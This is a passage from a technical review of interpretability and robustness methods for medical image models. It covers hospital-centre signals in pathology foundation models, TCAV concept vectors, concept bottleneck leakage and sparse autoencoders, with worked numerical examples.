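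The benefits also didn't reliably carry over to other hospitals. In 5 of 16 combinations of task and attribute, models that were fairer on the original data tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in 3 more the relation was positive but weak. The models that encoded less about patients' attributes were often the fairest in new settings, so a probe can help a hospital choose between models even when it can't show what information they use.

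### Which hospital a tissue slide came from

Laboratories stain tissue differently and digitise it on different scanners, so a slide carries traces of where it was made. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested how strongly ten foundation models encode these traces. They chose five cancer types and five medical centres from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection. Data existed for 20 of the 25 combinations of cancer type and centre. For each of these 20, the team took ten slides and ten patches from each slide, giving 2,000 patches in all.

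A linear probe on the embeddings of one model, Phikon-v2, identified the centre with an accuracy of 0.993 and the cancer type with an accuracy of 0.83. Always guessing the most common answer would score 0.25 on either task. The probe was more accurate for the centre than for the cancer type even though the cancers come from five different organs, including breast and liver. The paper doesn't say whether all patches from a slide were kept together in either the training or the test data. If they weren't, some of the accuracy on both tasks could come from recognising individual slides.

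Probe accuracy doesn't show whether cancer or centre has more influence on which patches lie close together. To measure this, de Jong and colleagues introduced the robustness index:

R = Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(yⱼ = yᵢ) / Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(cⱼ = cᵢ)

For each patch i, j runs over its 50 nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. The top counts the neighbours with the same cancer type y, and the bottom counts those from the same centre c. Suppose there are only two patches to score and each has five neighbours:

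| | Same cancer, same centre | Same cancer, other centre | Other cancer, same centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Patch B | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Patch A has two neighbours with its cancer type and four from its centre, so by itself it would score 0.5. Patch B has four neighbours with its cancer type and two from its centre. Adding the counts for both patches gives a combined score of 6/6, or 1.

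Only Virchow2 exceeded 1, with an index of 1.2. UNI2-h and the original Virchow reached 0.93, and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, below its predecessor's 0.84. Two patches picked at random from the collection have about a 21% chance of sharing a cancer type and the same chance of sharing a centre, so an embedding that placed patches at random would score about 1. One that grouped patches perfectly by cancer type and ignored the centre would score about 4, because a quarter of the neighbours would still share a centre by chance. Virchow2's embedding therefore reflects cancer type only slightly more than centre. An index near 1 can mean that an embedding reflects both properties strongly or reflects neither.

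De Jong and colleagues drew t-SNE maps of the same embeddings and coloured each map in two ways, by cancer type and by centre. The dots clustered somewhat by cancer type, but no model separated the types completely. They generally formed clearer groups by centre, and for Phikon-v2 the separation was almost perfect. Someone who saw only the cancer colours could have taken the partial clusters as a sign that the model had learned the disease. A t-SNE map can exaggerate clusters, as the previous section explained, but the probes and the index, which both use the full embedding, also show how strongly the models encode the centre.

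### A revised index and retrained models

The index has since changed. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) use a new version in PathoROB, a public benchmark that they present in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*. It covers 28 tissue classes from 34 medical centres. The new index leaves out neighbours that share both the class and the centre, as well as those that share neither, because their closeness could be due to either property or to something else:

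RI = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours with the same class from another centre, and OS is the number with another class from the same centre. Patches A and B have four of each, so they score 4/8, or 0.5. The new index runs from 0 to 1, so Virchow2's average of about 0.86 on PathoROB can't be compared with its earlier score of 1.2. Ebbert and Della Corte report that scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 across 20 models, and that correcting both the stain colours and the embeddings did not eliminate the loss of performance across centres.

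In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) found that the new index can be based on a small part of the data. They tested 20 models on Camelyon, a PathoROB collection of lymph node patches with and without cancer. After they excluded neighbours from a patch's own slide, most of its 11 nearest neighbours shared both its class and its centre. Depending on the model, between 54% and 90% of patches had no neighbour that counted towards the index, so different models were in effect scored on different patches.

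Their alternative gives every patch a margin:

margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

Here d_SO is the average cosine distance to the five nearest patches of the same class from other centres, and d_OS is the average distance to the five nearest patches of another class from the same centre. If these distances are 0.2 and 0.3, the margin is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. A negative margin means that patches from the same centre lie closer than patches of the same class.

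The median margin on Camelyon ranged from −0.44 for Hibou-L to 0.20 for Virchow2 and CONCH, and 13 of the 20 models had a positive median. But even Virchow2 had a margin of zero or less for 13% of patches, and in every model the worst tenth of patches had a negative average margin. A good average can hide a minority of images for which the centre matters more than the tissue. The margin is less useful for ranking models, because it agreed closely with the index. Both rankings were almost the reverse of the ranking by how accurately a nearest-neighbour probe could identify the centre.

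Grisi and colleagues also included DINOv2-B, a network trained on everyday photographs. The probe identified the centre from its embeddings with 91% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each centre), compared with 91% to 100% for the pathology models. As with race in chest X-rays, much of the information can be recovered from a network that wasn't trained on medical images, although here the probe was more accurate with several of the pathology models.

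Two papers from 2026 show that fine-tuning can reduce the influence of the centre. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) report that fine-tuning ten models raised their average PathoROB index from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2 improved from 0.47 to 0.81. Before fine-tuning, its embeddings of Camelyon images formed clusters that partly matched the centres and were unrelated to cancer. Images from three centres that used the same scanner formed a single cluster, which suggests that the scanner caused much of the grouping. After fine-tuning, the clusters matched cancer and no longer matched the centres, even though none of these centres had supplied images for the fine-tuning. Average performance on 63 slide-level tasks also rose slightly, from 54.9 to 56.6.

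Filiot and colleagues work for a company and did not publish their recipe. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) presents an open one, called SPECTRA. It uses slides of the same tissue prepared with 13 stains and digitised on seven scanners. Training pulls together the embeddings of the same spot under two conditions and pushes apart those of different spots. All the candidates for a match have the same stain and scanner, so recognising these does not help the network find the match. The index rose for all seven models tested, by 0.05 to 0.37. The developers used the same index to choose which stage of training to keep, so these gains may be somewhat overstated. The models also improved on slide classification tests that played no part in the choice.

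These results weaken one argument by de Jong and colleagues, who doubted that anyone could remove the centre's influence from a finished model without bias, because the directions for centre and biology probably overlap. Fine-tuning has greatly reduced that influence without an overall loss of performance, though some models got worse on particular tests. However, a probe can still identify the centre from a model with a high index. GenBio-PathFM had the highest index in Grisi and colleagues' Camelyon test, 0.84, and the probe identified the centre with 93% balanced accuracy.

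### From decodable to used

A pathology foundation model makes no diagnosis until someone adds a classifier, so whether the hospital affects the diagnosis depends on that classifier and its training data. De Jong and colleagues tested for this effect using the errors of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each patch the most common cancer type among its neighbours. When the classifier was wrong, they checked which centres the misleading neighbours came from. They limited the test to breast and colon cancer, the two types with patches from all five centres, so that by chance one misleading neighbour in five would share the patch's centre.

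The share was above one in five for every model. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the patch's own centre. For example, when the classifier mistook a colon cancer for a breast cancer, the nearest breast patches were nearly always from the same centre as the colon patch. This is strong evidence that traces of the centre contribute to this classifier's errors. But a nearest-neighbour classifier has to use distances in the whole embedding, whereas a linear classifier can give little weight to the directions that encode the centre.

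De Jong and colleagues therefore also examined a linear classifier, which failed more often on patches where the nearest-neighbour classifier made more centre-related errors. They take this as a sign that the centre affects both classifiers. This evidence is weaker, because a patch with little recognisable tissue would be difficult for any classifier.

Grisi and colleagues report a more direct test, in which they trained linear classifiers to recognise tissue classes from frozen embeddings and varied how closely class and centre were linked in the training images. As the link grew stronger, the classifiers tended to lose accuracy on test images where it didn't hold. Models with higher median margins lost less accuracy, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.93 on the three collections. The correlations were lower on centres absent from training, between 0.64 and 0.85, partly because new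 centres pose other difficulties. Because the embeddings stayed fixed while the training images changed, the results show that a classifier can learn to rely on the centre when this helps predict the training labels.

There is also evidence that a model can strongly encode an image's source and still perform well. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven models on nine prostate slides, each from a different patient. HistoEncoder, which was trained specifically on prostate tissue, made it easiest to identify the slide a patch came from, with 90% accuracy compared with 11% by chance. It also graded cancer best on slides not used to train its classifier, with 60% accuracy. Virchow2 revealed less about the slide (81%) but reached only 47% when grading new slides. Nine slides from one hospital are too few to settle the matter, and the study couldn't test differences between hospitals.

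*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance*, a study of soft tissue tumours, deliberately varied the staining and scanning. Several foundation models, including Virchow, still performed well, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains. In Grisi and colleagues' test, the probe identified the centre from Virchow's embeddings with 94% balanced accuracy, so a classifier can apparently work well on embeddings that reveal the centre if its training slides are varied enough.

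The chest X-ray models already include their output layers, so whether a given model uses race has a definite answer. The probes and fairness gaps do not provide that answer, because both compare different patients, who may also differ in age, disease severity or label quality. A direct test would have to change the racial information in an image or activation vector, keep the signs of disease the same and check whether the score changes. This is difficult while nobody knows which features of an X-ray reveal race.

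## Testing a layer for a named clinical concept

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to test whether a network's scores depend on a concept that people can illustrate with example images. The method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), uses a linear probe to find a direction for the concept and then measures how a class score changes along it. It is hard to know whether the direction represents only that concept.

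### From example images to a score

The procedure leaves the network's weights unchanged:

1. Gather images that show the concept and images that don't, usually a random selection.
2. Train a linear probe on one layer to separate the two groups.
3. Take the direction at right angles to the probe's boundary, pointing towards the concept images, and scale it to length 1. This is the concept activation vector, v.
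4. For each image of the class under study, calculate how fast the raw class score h changes as the activation vector a moves along v. This rate, the directional derivative, is S = ∇h(a) · v.
5. Count the share of images for which S is positive. This share is the TCAV score.
6. Repeat the procedure with other random images and test whether the scores differ consistently from chance.

Suppose a network that grades retinal photographs has a layer with three units. Two photographs with microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels) have activation vectors of (5, 1, 4) and (5, 3, 4), and two without have (1, 1, 1) and (1, 3, 1). The second unit doesn't help to tell the groups apart, and the best boundary lies at right angles to (4, 0, 3). Dividing by that vector's length, 5, gives v = (0.8, 0, 0.6). Suppose the later layers calculate the raw score for mild retinopathy as

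h = max(0, a₁ − a₂) − 0.5a₃

A step of 0.1 along v adds 0.08 to the first activation and 0.06 to the third. For four photographs of mild retinopathy, it has these effects:

| Activation vector | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 2) | 2.00 | 2.05 | +0.05 |
| (3, 2, 1) | 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.05 |
| (5, 2, 3) | 1.50 | 1.55 | +0.05 |
| (1, 3, 2) | −1.00 | −1.03 | −0.03 |

The score rises for three of the four photographs, so the TCAV score is 0.75. It would still be 0.75 if the last score had fallen by 3 instead of 0.03, because the method uses only the sign of each change. The raw class score is a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer, so for that layer S is the same for every image and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

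Any two groups of images yield a direction, even if the images within each group have nothing in particular in common. In the example, the arbitrary direction (1, 0, 0) also scores 0.75. Reversing a direction reverses the sign of every derivative, so the scores of random directions should average about 0.5. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the direction, typically 500 times, with different random images each time, and keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its mean score differs from 0.5. This protects against meaningless directions but not against a second property shared by all the concept images, because those images are the same in every run and the mistake would recur.

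Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on a case with a known answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions that named the class, and varied how often the captions were wrong. They used accuracy on pictures without captions to measure how much each network relied on the picture itself. For cabs, the networks relied mainly on the picture however often the captions were wrong, and for cucumbers the balance between picture and caption varied. The TCAV scores closely followed both patterns. But signs of disease are harder to separate than a caption and a cab, because they tend to occur together in the same patients.

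### Retinas, cell nuclei and moles

Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). For grade 4, the signs that doctors look for scored high and an irrelevant one scored low. For grade 1, microaneurysms scored high, as they should, but so did a concept labelled "aneurysms", a sign of a higher grade. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and the doctor they consulted said she would like it to give aneurysms less weight at grade 1. The TCAV result is a plausible explanation for this error, but nobody tested it by reducing that weight, and the paper doesn't report how many photographs defined each concept.

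Some clinical signs are matters of degree. Pathologists grade breast cancer partly by how large and irregular the cell nuclei are, and sorting nuclei into "large" and "not large" discards much of that information. In *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018) replaced the classifier with a linear regression, which finds the direction in which a measurement increases fastest. They fine-tuned a network on more than 40,000 lymph node patches to detect breast cancer, and it reached 92.4% accuracy. They then measured the nuclei's average area, two aspects of their shape and three of their texture in 300 patches of breast tissue from another collection, where annotators had outlined the nuclei.

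They also introduced a score that takes the size of the changes into account:

Br = R² × (mean of S / standard deviation of S)

R² is the share of the measurement's variation that the regression explains. In the retinal example, the four values of S are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.3, with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.35. If R² were 0.8, Br would be 0.69. The team then divided all the scores by the largest absolute value, so they lie between −1 and 1. Br doesn't measure how much a concept matters, since a tiny effect scores high if it is nearly the same in every image.

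Texture mattered most. Contrast inside the nuclei pushed the network towards "tumour", with a TCAV score of 0.75 and a Br of 0.25. Another texture measure, called correlation, pushed it strongly the other way, with scores of 0.1 and −1. The regression found no stable direction for the Euler coefficient, a shape measure, yet its p-value was 0.01 with TCAV and 1.0 with Br. Graziani and colleagues connect the contrast result with the unusually dark nuclei that pathologists regard as a sign of cancer. They also note that the scores agree with the plain correlation between each measurement and the network's output, which was 0.41 for contrast. That agreement is reassuring, but it also means that looking inside the network added little to the conclusion.

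In *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, Lucieri, Malik and colleagues (2020) tested whether a network that sorts moles, melanomas and seborrheic keratoses uses the same signs as dermatologists. They used dermoscopy images of moles and melanomas, 823 from the derm7pt collection and 200 from PH². Experts had labelled the images for signs such as streaks, dots and the blue-whitish veil, a hazy blue patch that suggests melanoma. For each sign, they fitted 20 directions in one layer and compared them with 50 directions fitted to random labels.

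With derm7pt, the results matched the textbooks. Regular streaks, regular dots and a typical pigment network (an even grid of brown lines) raised the score for "mole", while their irregular versions and the blue-whitish veil lowered it. The effects on the "melanoma" score were reversed. With the smaller PH² collection, many of the concept classifiers did little better than chance, and the team left out those below 55% accuracy. The remaining concepts again affected the scores as expected. Lucieri and colleagues conclude that such networks learn and use signs similar to those dermatologists use.

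Another explanation is that the directions may partly reflect the diagnosis. Irregular streaks are more common in melanomas, so a classifier can partly succeed at detecting them by separating melanomas from moles. Lucieri and colleagues balanced the numbers of images with and without each sign, but they don't report balancing the diagnoses. If every "irregular" direction mostly meant "unlike a mole", it would lower the mole score and raise the other two. Their results were close to this pattern, with most signs of melanoma also raising the score for seborrheic keratosis, a benign growth. They point out that dots and blue-grey areas do occur in these growths, which may also partly explain the result.

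### When the direction stands for something else

Correlated concepts can mislead TCAV even if one of them has no effect on the class score. Suppose one unit detects microaneurysms, another detects fatty deposits, and the class score rises with deposits but doesn't depend on microaneurysms. If every concept image has both and every comparison image has neither, their activation vectors are (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the concept direction is (0.71, 0.71). The class score rises along this direction for every image, so microaneurysms get the maximum TCAV score of 1 despite having no effect.

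Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, produced this effect with artificial pictures of coloured, textured shapes. When colour and shape were independent, the class "striped triangles" was sensitive to stripes and triangles, as expected. When only triangles could be red in the training pictures, red also got a high score. The network had correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles, so it probably wasn't relying on red. Red scored high because the directions for red and triangle had become more alike.

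Results can also depend on the layer. In the retinal example, a step along v raises the next layer's unit max(0, a₁ − a₂) for three of the photographs and leaves it at 0 for the fourth, so no single step in the next layer would reproduce its effect on all four. Nicolson and colleagues prove that two directions in different layers can match for every image only if the calculation between the layers is linear, apart from a possible repeating component that is unlikely to occur in practice. In their artificial pictures, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on one class when tested in one layer and a negative influence when tested in the next, although both layers encoded shape with over 93% accuracy.

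To measure how common such disagreements are, they scored each combination of concept and class from 0 (layers evenly split) to 1 (all layers agree). If three of four layers agreed, the score would be 0.5. The average was 0.84 for the artificial pictures and 0.87 for a network trained on ImageNet. Outright contradiction was rare, but 23% and 14% of combinations, respectively, scored 0.5 or less.

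A direction can also depend on where in the image the concept appears. A convolutional layer keeps a separate set of activations for each position, so concept images with stripes on the left give a direction that represents "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues detect this by splitting the direction by position and calculating the length of each piece. The concept can't affect the TCAV score at positions where the length is near zero.

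They recommend fitting directions in several layers, mapping these lengths, and checking whether the directions for related concepts have the expected cosine similarities. The directions for regular and irregular streaks, for example, should differ. The team tried these checks on a melanoma network with an AUC of 0.91, using 12 clinical signs from derm7pt and three possible confounders that they labelled themselves: rulers, dark corners and dark borders.

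Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither of their two sets of clinical directions can give meaningful TCAV scores, although the results at first seemed to support the network. Irregular signs raised the melanoma score, results were consistent across most layers, and the confounders often had no significant effect. But with random images as the comparison group, the classifiers for the clinical signs were only 50–65% accurate. Comparing each sign with images that lacked it raised accuracy to 60–75%, still well below the 80–90% for the confounders. Signs with opposite meanings also now often had the most similar directions. For example, the direction for regular vascular structures was more similar to the one for irregular vascular structures than to that of any other sign. This is probably because both signs had the same comparison images, so both directions partly represented "has some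 vascular structure".

The scores still agreed with the textbooks, and they were similar for the better and the worse classifiers. Agreement with the textbooks is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents its concept, which also weakens the case Lucieri and colleagues made with the same collection. The test for rulers was inconclusive because rulers had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in a later one. There was weak evidence that dark corners affected the score. Randomly flipping the concept images made the confounder directions more accurate and produced significant results in more layers, so a null result for a confounder may only reflect a poor set of examples.

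### Layers trained to hold concepts

A developer can train a layer to represent named concepts instead of searching a finished network for them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) studies models in which one hidden layer has exactly one unit per named concept. The training images have labels for both the concepts and the diagnosis, and the later layers receive only the concept scores.

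Suppose such a model calculates the severity of knee arthritis as 0.5 + 0.8 × joint narrowing + 0.4 × bone spurs. If the narrowing score is 2 and the spur score is 1, the severity is 2.5. A radiologist who sees that the apparent spur is a flaw in the X-ray can set the spur score to 0, which lowers the severity to 2.1. This shows how the model uses the spur score, but as Koh and colleagues stress, it doesn't show that spurs cause arthritis, because a symptom can also help predict severity.

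The two parts can be trained in three ways. Independent training trains the second part on the true concept labels, sequential training trains it on the scores from the already trained first part, and joint training adjusts both parts at once. On 36,369 knee X-rays with ten concepts, the typical error in a four-level severity grade was 0.42 for the joint and sequential models and 0.44 for an ordinary network. The bottleneck reduced accuracy in a bird recognition task with 112 concepts, where the joint model misclassified 19.9% of photographs, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network and about 24% for the independent and sequential models.

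Linear probes on the ordinary knee network predicted the concepts with a typical error of 0.68, compared with 0.53 to 0.54 for the bottleneck models. This is another reason to be cautious about TCAV, because an ordinary network may represent a clinical concept only roughly along any single direction.

### Concept scores that carry extra information

A bottleneck explains a diagnosis only if each unit holds its concept and nothing else. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that units can hold more. They trained a network on equal numbers of odd and even handwritten digits, leaving out all fours and fives, to score each image for two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They then froze this network and trained a second one to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. The right answer for both concepts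 was always no, so the concepts revealed nothing about whether a digit was odd. The second network should therefore have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

This is called leakage, and it happens because the scores are probabilities. One digit might get 0.02 for "is a four" and another 0.001. Both scores mean no, but the difference reflects how far each image lies from the decision boundary, which depends on its general appearance. The scores for "is a four" largely followed the direction in which the digit images vary most, and position along that direction alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy. Similarly, a bone spur score of 0.10 instead of 0.05 could give the later layers information about the hospital.

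*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the leak as the information that the scores ĉ provide about the label y beyond what the yes-or-no concepts c provide:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

In the digit experiment, the first term is 1 bit. An accuracy of 69% leaves at most 0.89 bits of uncertainty, so the scores leak at least 0.11 bits.

Mahinpei and colleagues had already trained the concept part without reference to the final task, which was supposed to prevent leakage. Leakage was worse under joint training with an incomplete list of concepts. They made artificial data in which the label was positive if at least two of three independent concepts were present, and gave the bottleneck only two of them. The true values of those two predict the label with an AUC of 0.875, but the model reached 0.999, so its scores for them must have also carried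 information about the third. Adding a spare unit for the missing concept didn't help reliably, and neither did making the units uncorrelated, because uncorrelated numbers can still depend on each other. Rounding every score to yes or no doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together describe an image quite well.

*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) fixes in advance which concepts belong to each class, so two classes can differ only through the concepts that distinguish them. This leaves no trained second part that could use small differences in the concept scores. The scores may still depend on the wrong evidence. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), which used images of birds and knee X-rays, found that a concept score can be accurate even when it relies partly on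 features outside that concept.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is desirable because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. A model whose list lacks "scales", for example, can't recognise reptiles well unless that information leaks through. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training the model to predict well even when a person has replaced all its concept scores with the true values, so that corrections still work despite the leakage. This answers the worry that leakage makes corrections unpredictable, but it doesn't help a clinic find out whether the hospital affects the diagnosis, because a confounder can leak in the same way as useful information. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that reliance on such shortcuts is a legitimate concern but treats it as a problem of neural networks in general.

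Recent medical versions handle the trade-off in different ways. Siebert (2025), in *Lightweight, Transparent, and Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Diabetic Retinopathy Grading*, kept probability scores to make up for missing concepts and performed nearly as well as an ordinary network. *TRACE* (2026), a model that uses MRI scans to assess how brain tumours respond to treatment, blocks every path around its concepts and offers a formal proof that no image features bypass them. However, the paper acknowledges that the concepts' learned embeddings may carry more information than the concept values. This would be the same kind of leak as in the digit experiment, which also had no path around the bottleneck.

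*Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage in a model for diagnosing ARDS, a severe form of lung failure. The model's concept scores held less information about one another than those of a standard bottleneck, but about as much extra information about the diagnosis. The paper counts this as less leakage overall, but the extra information about the diagnosis, which stayed about the same, matters most for explaining a diagnosis.

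*Knee-xRAI* (2026) grades knee arthritis from named features and tests their use by removing them. When joint narrowing was removed, the share of grade 4 knees that the model recognised fell from 88% to 0%, and the share of grade 3 knees fell from 76% to 19%. The model should behave this way, because the grades depend on joint narrowing by definition. The bone spur scores are less trustworthy, so a unit named "bone spur" can feed into a grade without detecting bone spurs very well. On the outer side of the thigh bone, the scores' agreement with human labels fell from a kappa of 0.67 in validation to 0.10 on 75 test images, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

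### Concept labels from image-text models

All these methods need images with concept labels, and having specialists label them is expensive. An image-text model can label images in bulk. One of its networks turns images into embeddings, and another does the same for phrases. Training on captioned images brings each image's embedding close to its caption's. To label a collection for "blue-whitish veil", a researcher embeds the phrase, calculates its cosine similarity to each image's embedding, and labels the images above a threshold as having the sign. MONET, which Chanwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2024, is an image-text model for dermatology trained on images and text from the medical literature.

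*Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) presents a model that doesn't need hand-labelled concepts. For each tissue slide, it displays the 20 most influential patches and how much each concept contributed to the verdict of "tumour" or "normal". But these explanations are only as good as the concept scores. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that automatic labels require concepts that people can put into words and an image-text model that understands them, requirements that are hard to meet in a specialised field. Models built on such labels still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, which suggests that their concept lists are incomplete.

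Captions may also add errors. Caption writers describe what they find notable, so a caption that doesn't mention a ruler is no evidence that the photograph lacks one. If captions mention ulcers mostly when the photograph shows a cancer, the model may place the word "ulcer" close to photographs of cancers without ulcers.

Even a fairly accurate labelling model is unreliable when the sign is rare. Suppose 500 of 10,000 photographs show a blue-whitish veil, and the model correctly labels 90% of those with a veil and 90% of those without. It flags 450 photographs with a veil and 950 without one, so 68% of the supposed examples are wrong. If the false examples are mostly other dark lesions, a concept activation vector fitted to the flagged photographs will point largely towards dark lesions. Repeating the fit with new random images won't reveal the mistake, but a dermatologist who checked 100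 of the flagged photographs would see it immediately.

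## Splitting a layer into sparse features

A concept activation vector requires a concept that somebody has already named. A sparse autoencoder instead splits a layer's activation vectors into a large set of features, which people or language models then try to name. In principle, one of these features could correspond to a sign of disease that nobody has described. Researchers have used this method to find many features with plausible names in medical image models, but language models supplied most of the names.

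### From one vector to a few active features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activation vectors of another network, whose weights stay fixed. In the basic version, which Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) used in *MedSAE*, an encoder turns the activation vector x into a longer list of feature activations f, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from f:

f = max(0, Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)

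x̂ = W_d f + b

Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies each direction by that feature's activation and adds up the results. Training minimises

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term, weighted by λ, penalizes the total activation and so pushes most features to 0 for any given image.

Suppose a layer in a chest X-ray model has two units, the autoencoder has three features, and b is 0. For an activation vector of (1.2, 1.6), the encoder gives:

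| Feature | Direction | Encoder weights | Encoder bias | Before ReLU | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Pacemaker | (0, 1) | (−1.5, 1) | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Enlarged heart | (0.6, 0.8) | (3, 4) | −8 | 2 | 2 |

The decoder calculates 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), so the reconstruction is exact. Activating the effusion feature at 1.2 and the pacemaker feature at 1.6 would also rebuild the vector exactly, but the total activation would be 2.8 instead of 2, so the penalty favours the single feature.

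That preference assumes that few features occur together, which can be wrong. If a patient has both an effusion and a pacemaker, each with strength 2, the activation vector is (2, 2). The encoder gives 0 for both and 6 for an enlarged heart, and the reconstruction is (3.6, 4.8). Training would correct this mistake if the combination were common, but a rare combination adds little to the average loss.

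Autoencoders use so many features because of superposition, in which a layer holds more features than it has units. If those features seldom occur together, a large enough autoencoder could represent each one separately. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, 2024) expanded a 768-number embedding into 49,152 features. On average, 13.6 features were active for an X-ray, and the features together accounted for 84.3% of the embeddings' variance.

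All this assumes that a layer combines features by adding their directions. Renzulli and colleagues tested this assumption on MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and their reports. They pasted two X-rays into opposite corners of a blank image and tried to rebuild the combined image's embedding as a weighted sum of the two separate embeddings. The match was close, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97. The two weights averaged 0.49 each but varied widely, so many combined embeddings were far from an even mixture.

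The penalty also makes activations too small. In the example with λ = 0.1, the loss for the enlarged heart is lowest at an activation of 1.95, not 2. Abdulaal and colleagues reduce this effect by using one part of the encoder to determine whether a feature is active and another to determine how strongly. Several newer studies drop the penalty and use a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest activations in each batch of vectors. With a target of 48 features per vector and 1,000 vectors in a batch, it keeps the 48,000 largest. Many of these studies also use a Matryoshka autoencoder, which is trained to rebuild the vector from the first few hundred features alone, then from a larger set that includes them, and so on. This encourages broad features early in the list and more specific ones later.

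### CT and MRI slices, and an untrained network

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) applied the method to BiomedParse, a foundation model for biomedical images, and DINOv3, a general-purpose foundation model. They used 909,873 two-dimensional images from 1,844 CT and MRI scans and kept all scans from three of the ten institutions for testing. As a control, they trained autoencoders on a copy of BiomedParse with random weights. For each of the three networks, they tried 32 versions of the autoencoder, with up to 8,192 features.

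| | BiomedParse | DINOv3 | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance rebuilt | 0.890–0.941 | 0.649–0.841 | 0.587–0.915 |
| AUC from the full embedding | 0.907 | 0.912 | not reported |
| Best AUC from sparse features | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.651 |
| Coherence score of the ten best features | 0.036–0.394 | 0.356–0.714 | 0.038–0.202 |

The autoencoders often rebuilt the random network's embeddings well, but simple classifiers using the resulting features recognised anatomy with AUCs of only 0.606 to 0.651. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't show that the features mean anything. *PSF-Med* (2026), for example, applies a ready-made autoencoder to MedGemma, a medical language model that also accepts images, and reports that only 0.54% of the variance remains unexplained. This suggests that the reconstruction is accurate, but doesn't show what the features represent.

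Wesp and colleagues report that ten features recover 87.8% of BiomedParse's AUC and 82.4% of DINOv3's. These percentages overstate how well the features perform, because random guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and would "recover" 55% of an AUC of 0.907. The ten features recover about 73% of BiomedParse's gain over chance and about 61% of DINOv3's. The 55%, 73% and 61% figures are calculated from the published results and don't appear in the paper.

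To measure whether a feature has a consistent meaning, the team looked at the organs visible in the ten images that activated it most. Coherence, C, is the average overlap between the organ lists of two images, calculated as the number of organs on both lists divided by the number on either. Specificity, S, is higher when the images show few kinds of organ:

S = 1 − H / log 121

H is the entropy of the organ counts, and 121 is the number of organ labels. The final score is C × S. If all ten images show the same 11 organs, C is 1, S is 0.5 and the score is 0.5. If they all show only the liver, the score is 1.

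DINOv3 did best on this measure, even though its training didn't focus on medical images. The random network scored well below DINOv3, but its range overlapped with BiomedParse's, so some versions of the BiomedParse autoencoder were no more coherent than the random network's better ones. Wesp and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the random network falls well below both trained models. The score may also be too high for features that respond to one patient. Each scan supplied nearly 500 slices on average, and neighbouring slices show almost the same organs, so such a feature would look very coherent if its ten images all came from that patient's scan. The paper doesn't mention a rule against this.

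For each of the 100 highest-scoring features of each trained model, MedGemma wrote a description based on five of the feature's top images and their metadata, such as the type of scan and the patient's age. A second copy of MedGemma received the same images, that description and descriptions of four other features, and ranked the five descriptions by how well they fitted the images. It ranked the correct description first for 83 of DINOv3's 100 features and 70 of BiomedParse's, compared with 20 expected by chance.

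This shows that the descriptions fit the images they came from better than descriptions of other features do, but not that they predict which new images will activate the feature. The alternatives may also have been easy to reject, since a description of a knee MRI clearly doesn't fit an abdominal CT scan. The team left the random network out of this test because its features lacked meaningful structure on the other measures, so we don't know how many of them MedGemma could have described convincingly.

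The named features covered the type of scan, the viewing plane, anatomy and demographics. They were unlikely to include diseases, because the collection excludes pathological cases. No clinician judged the names, and Wesp and colleagues call expert evaluation a key next step.

### Studies of disease

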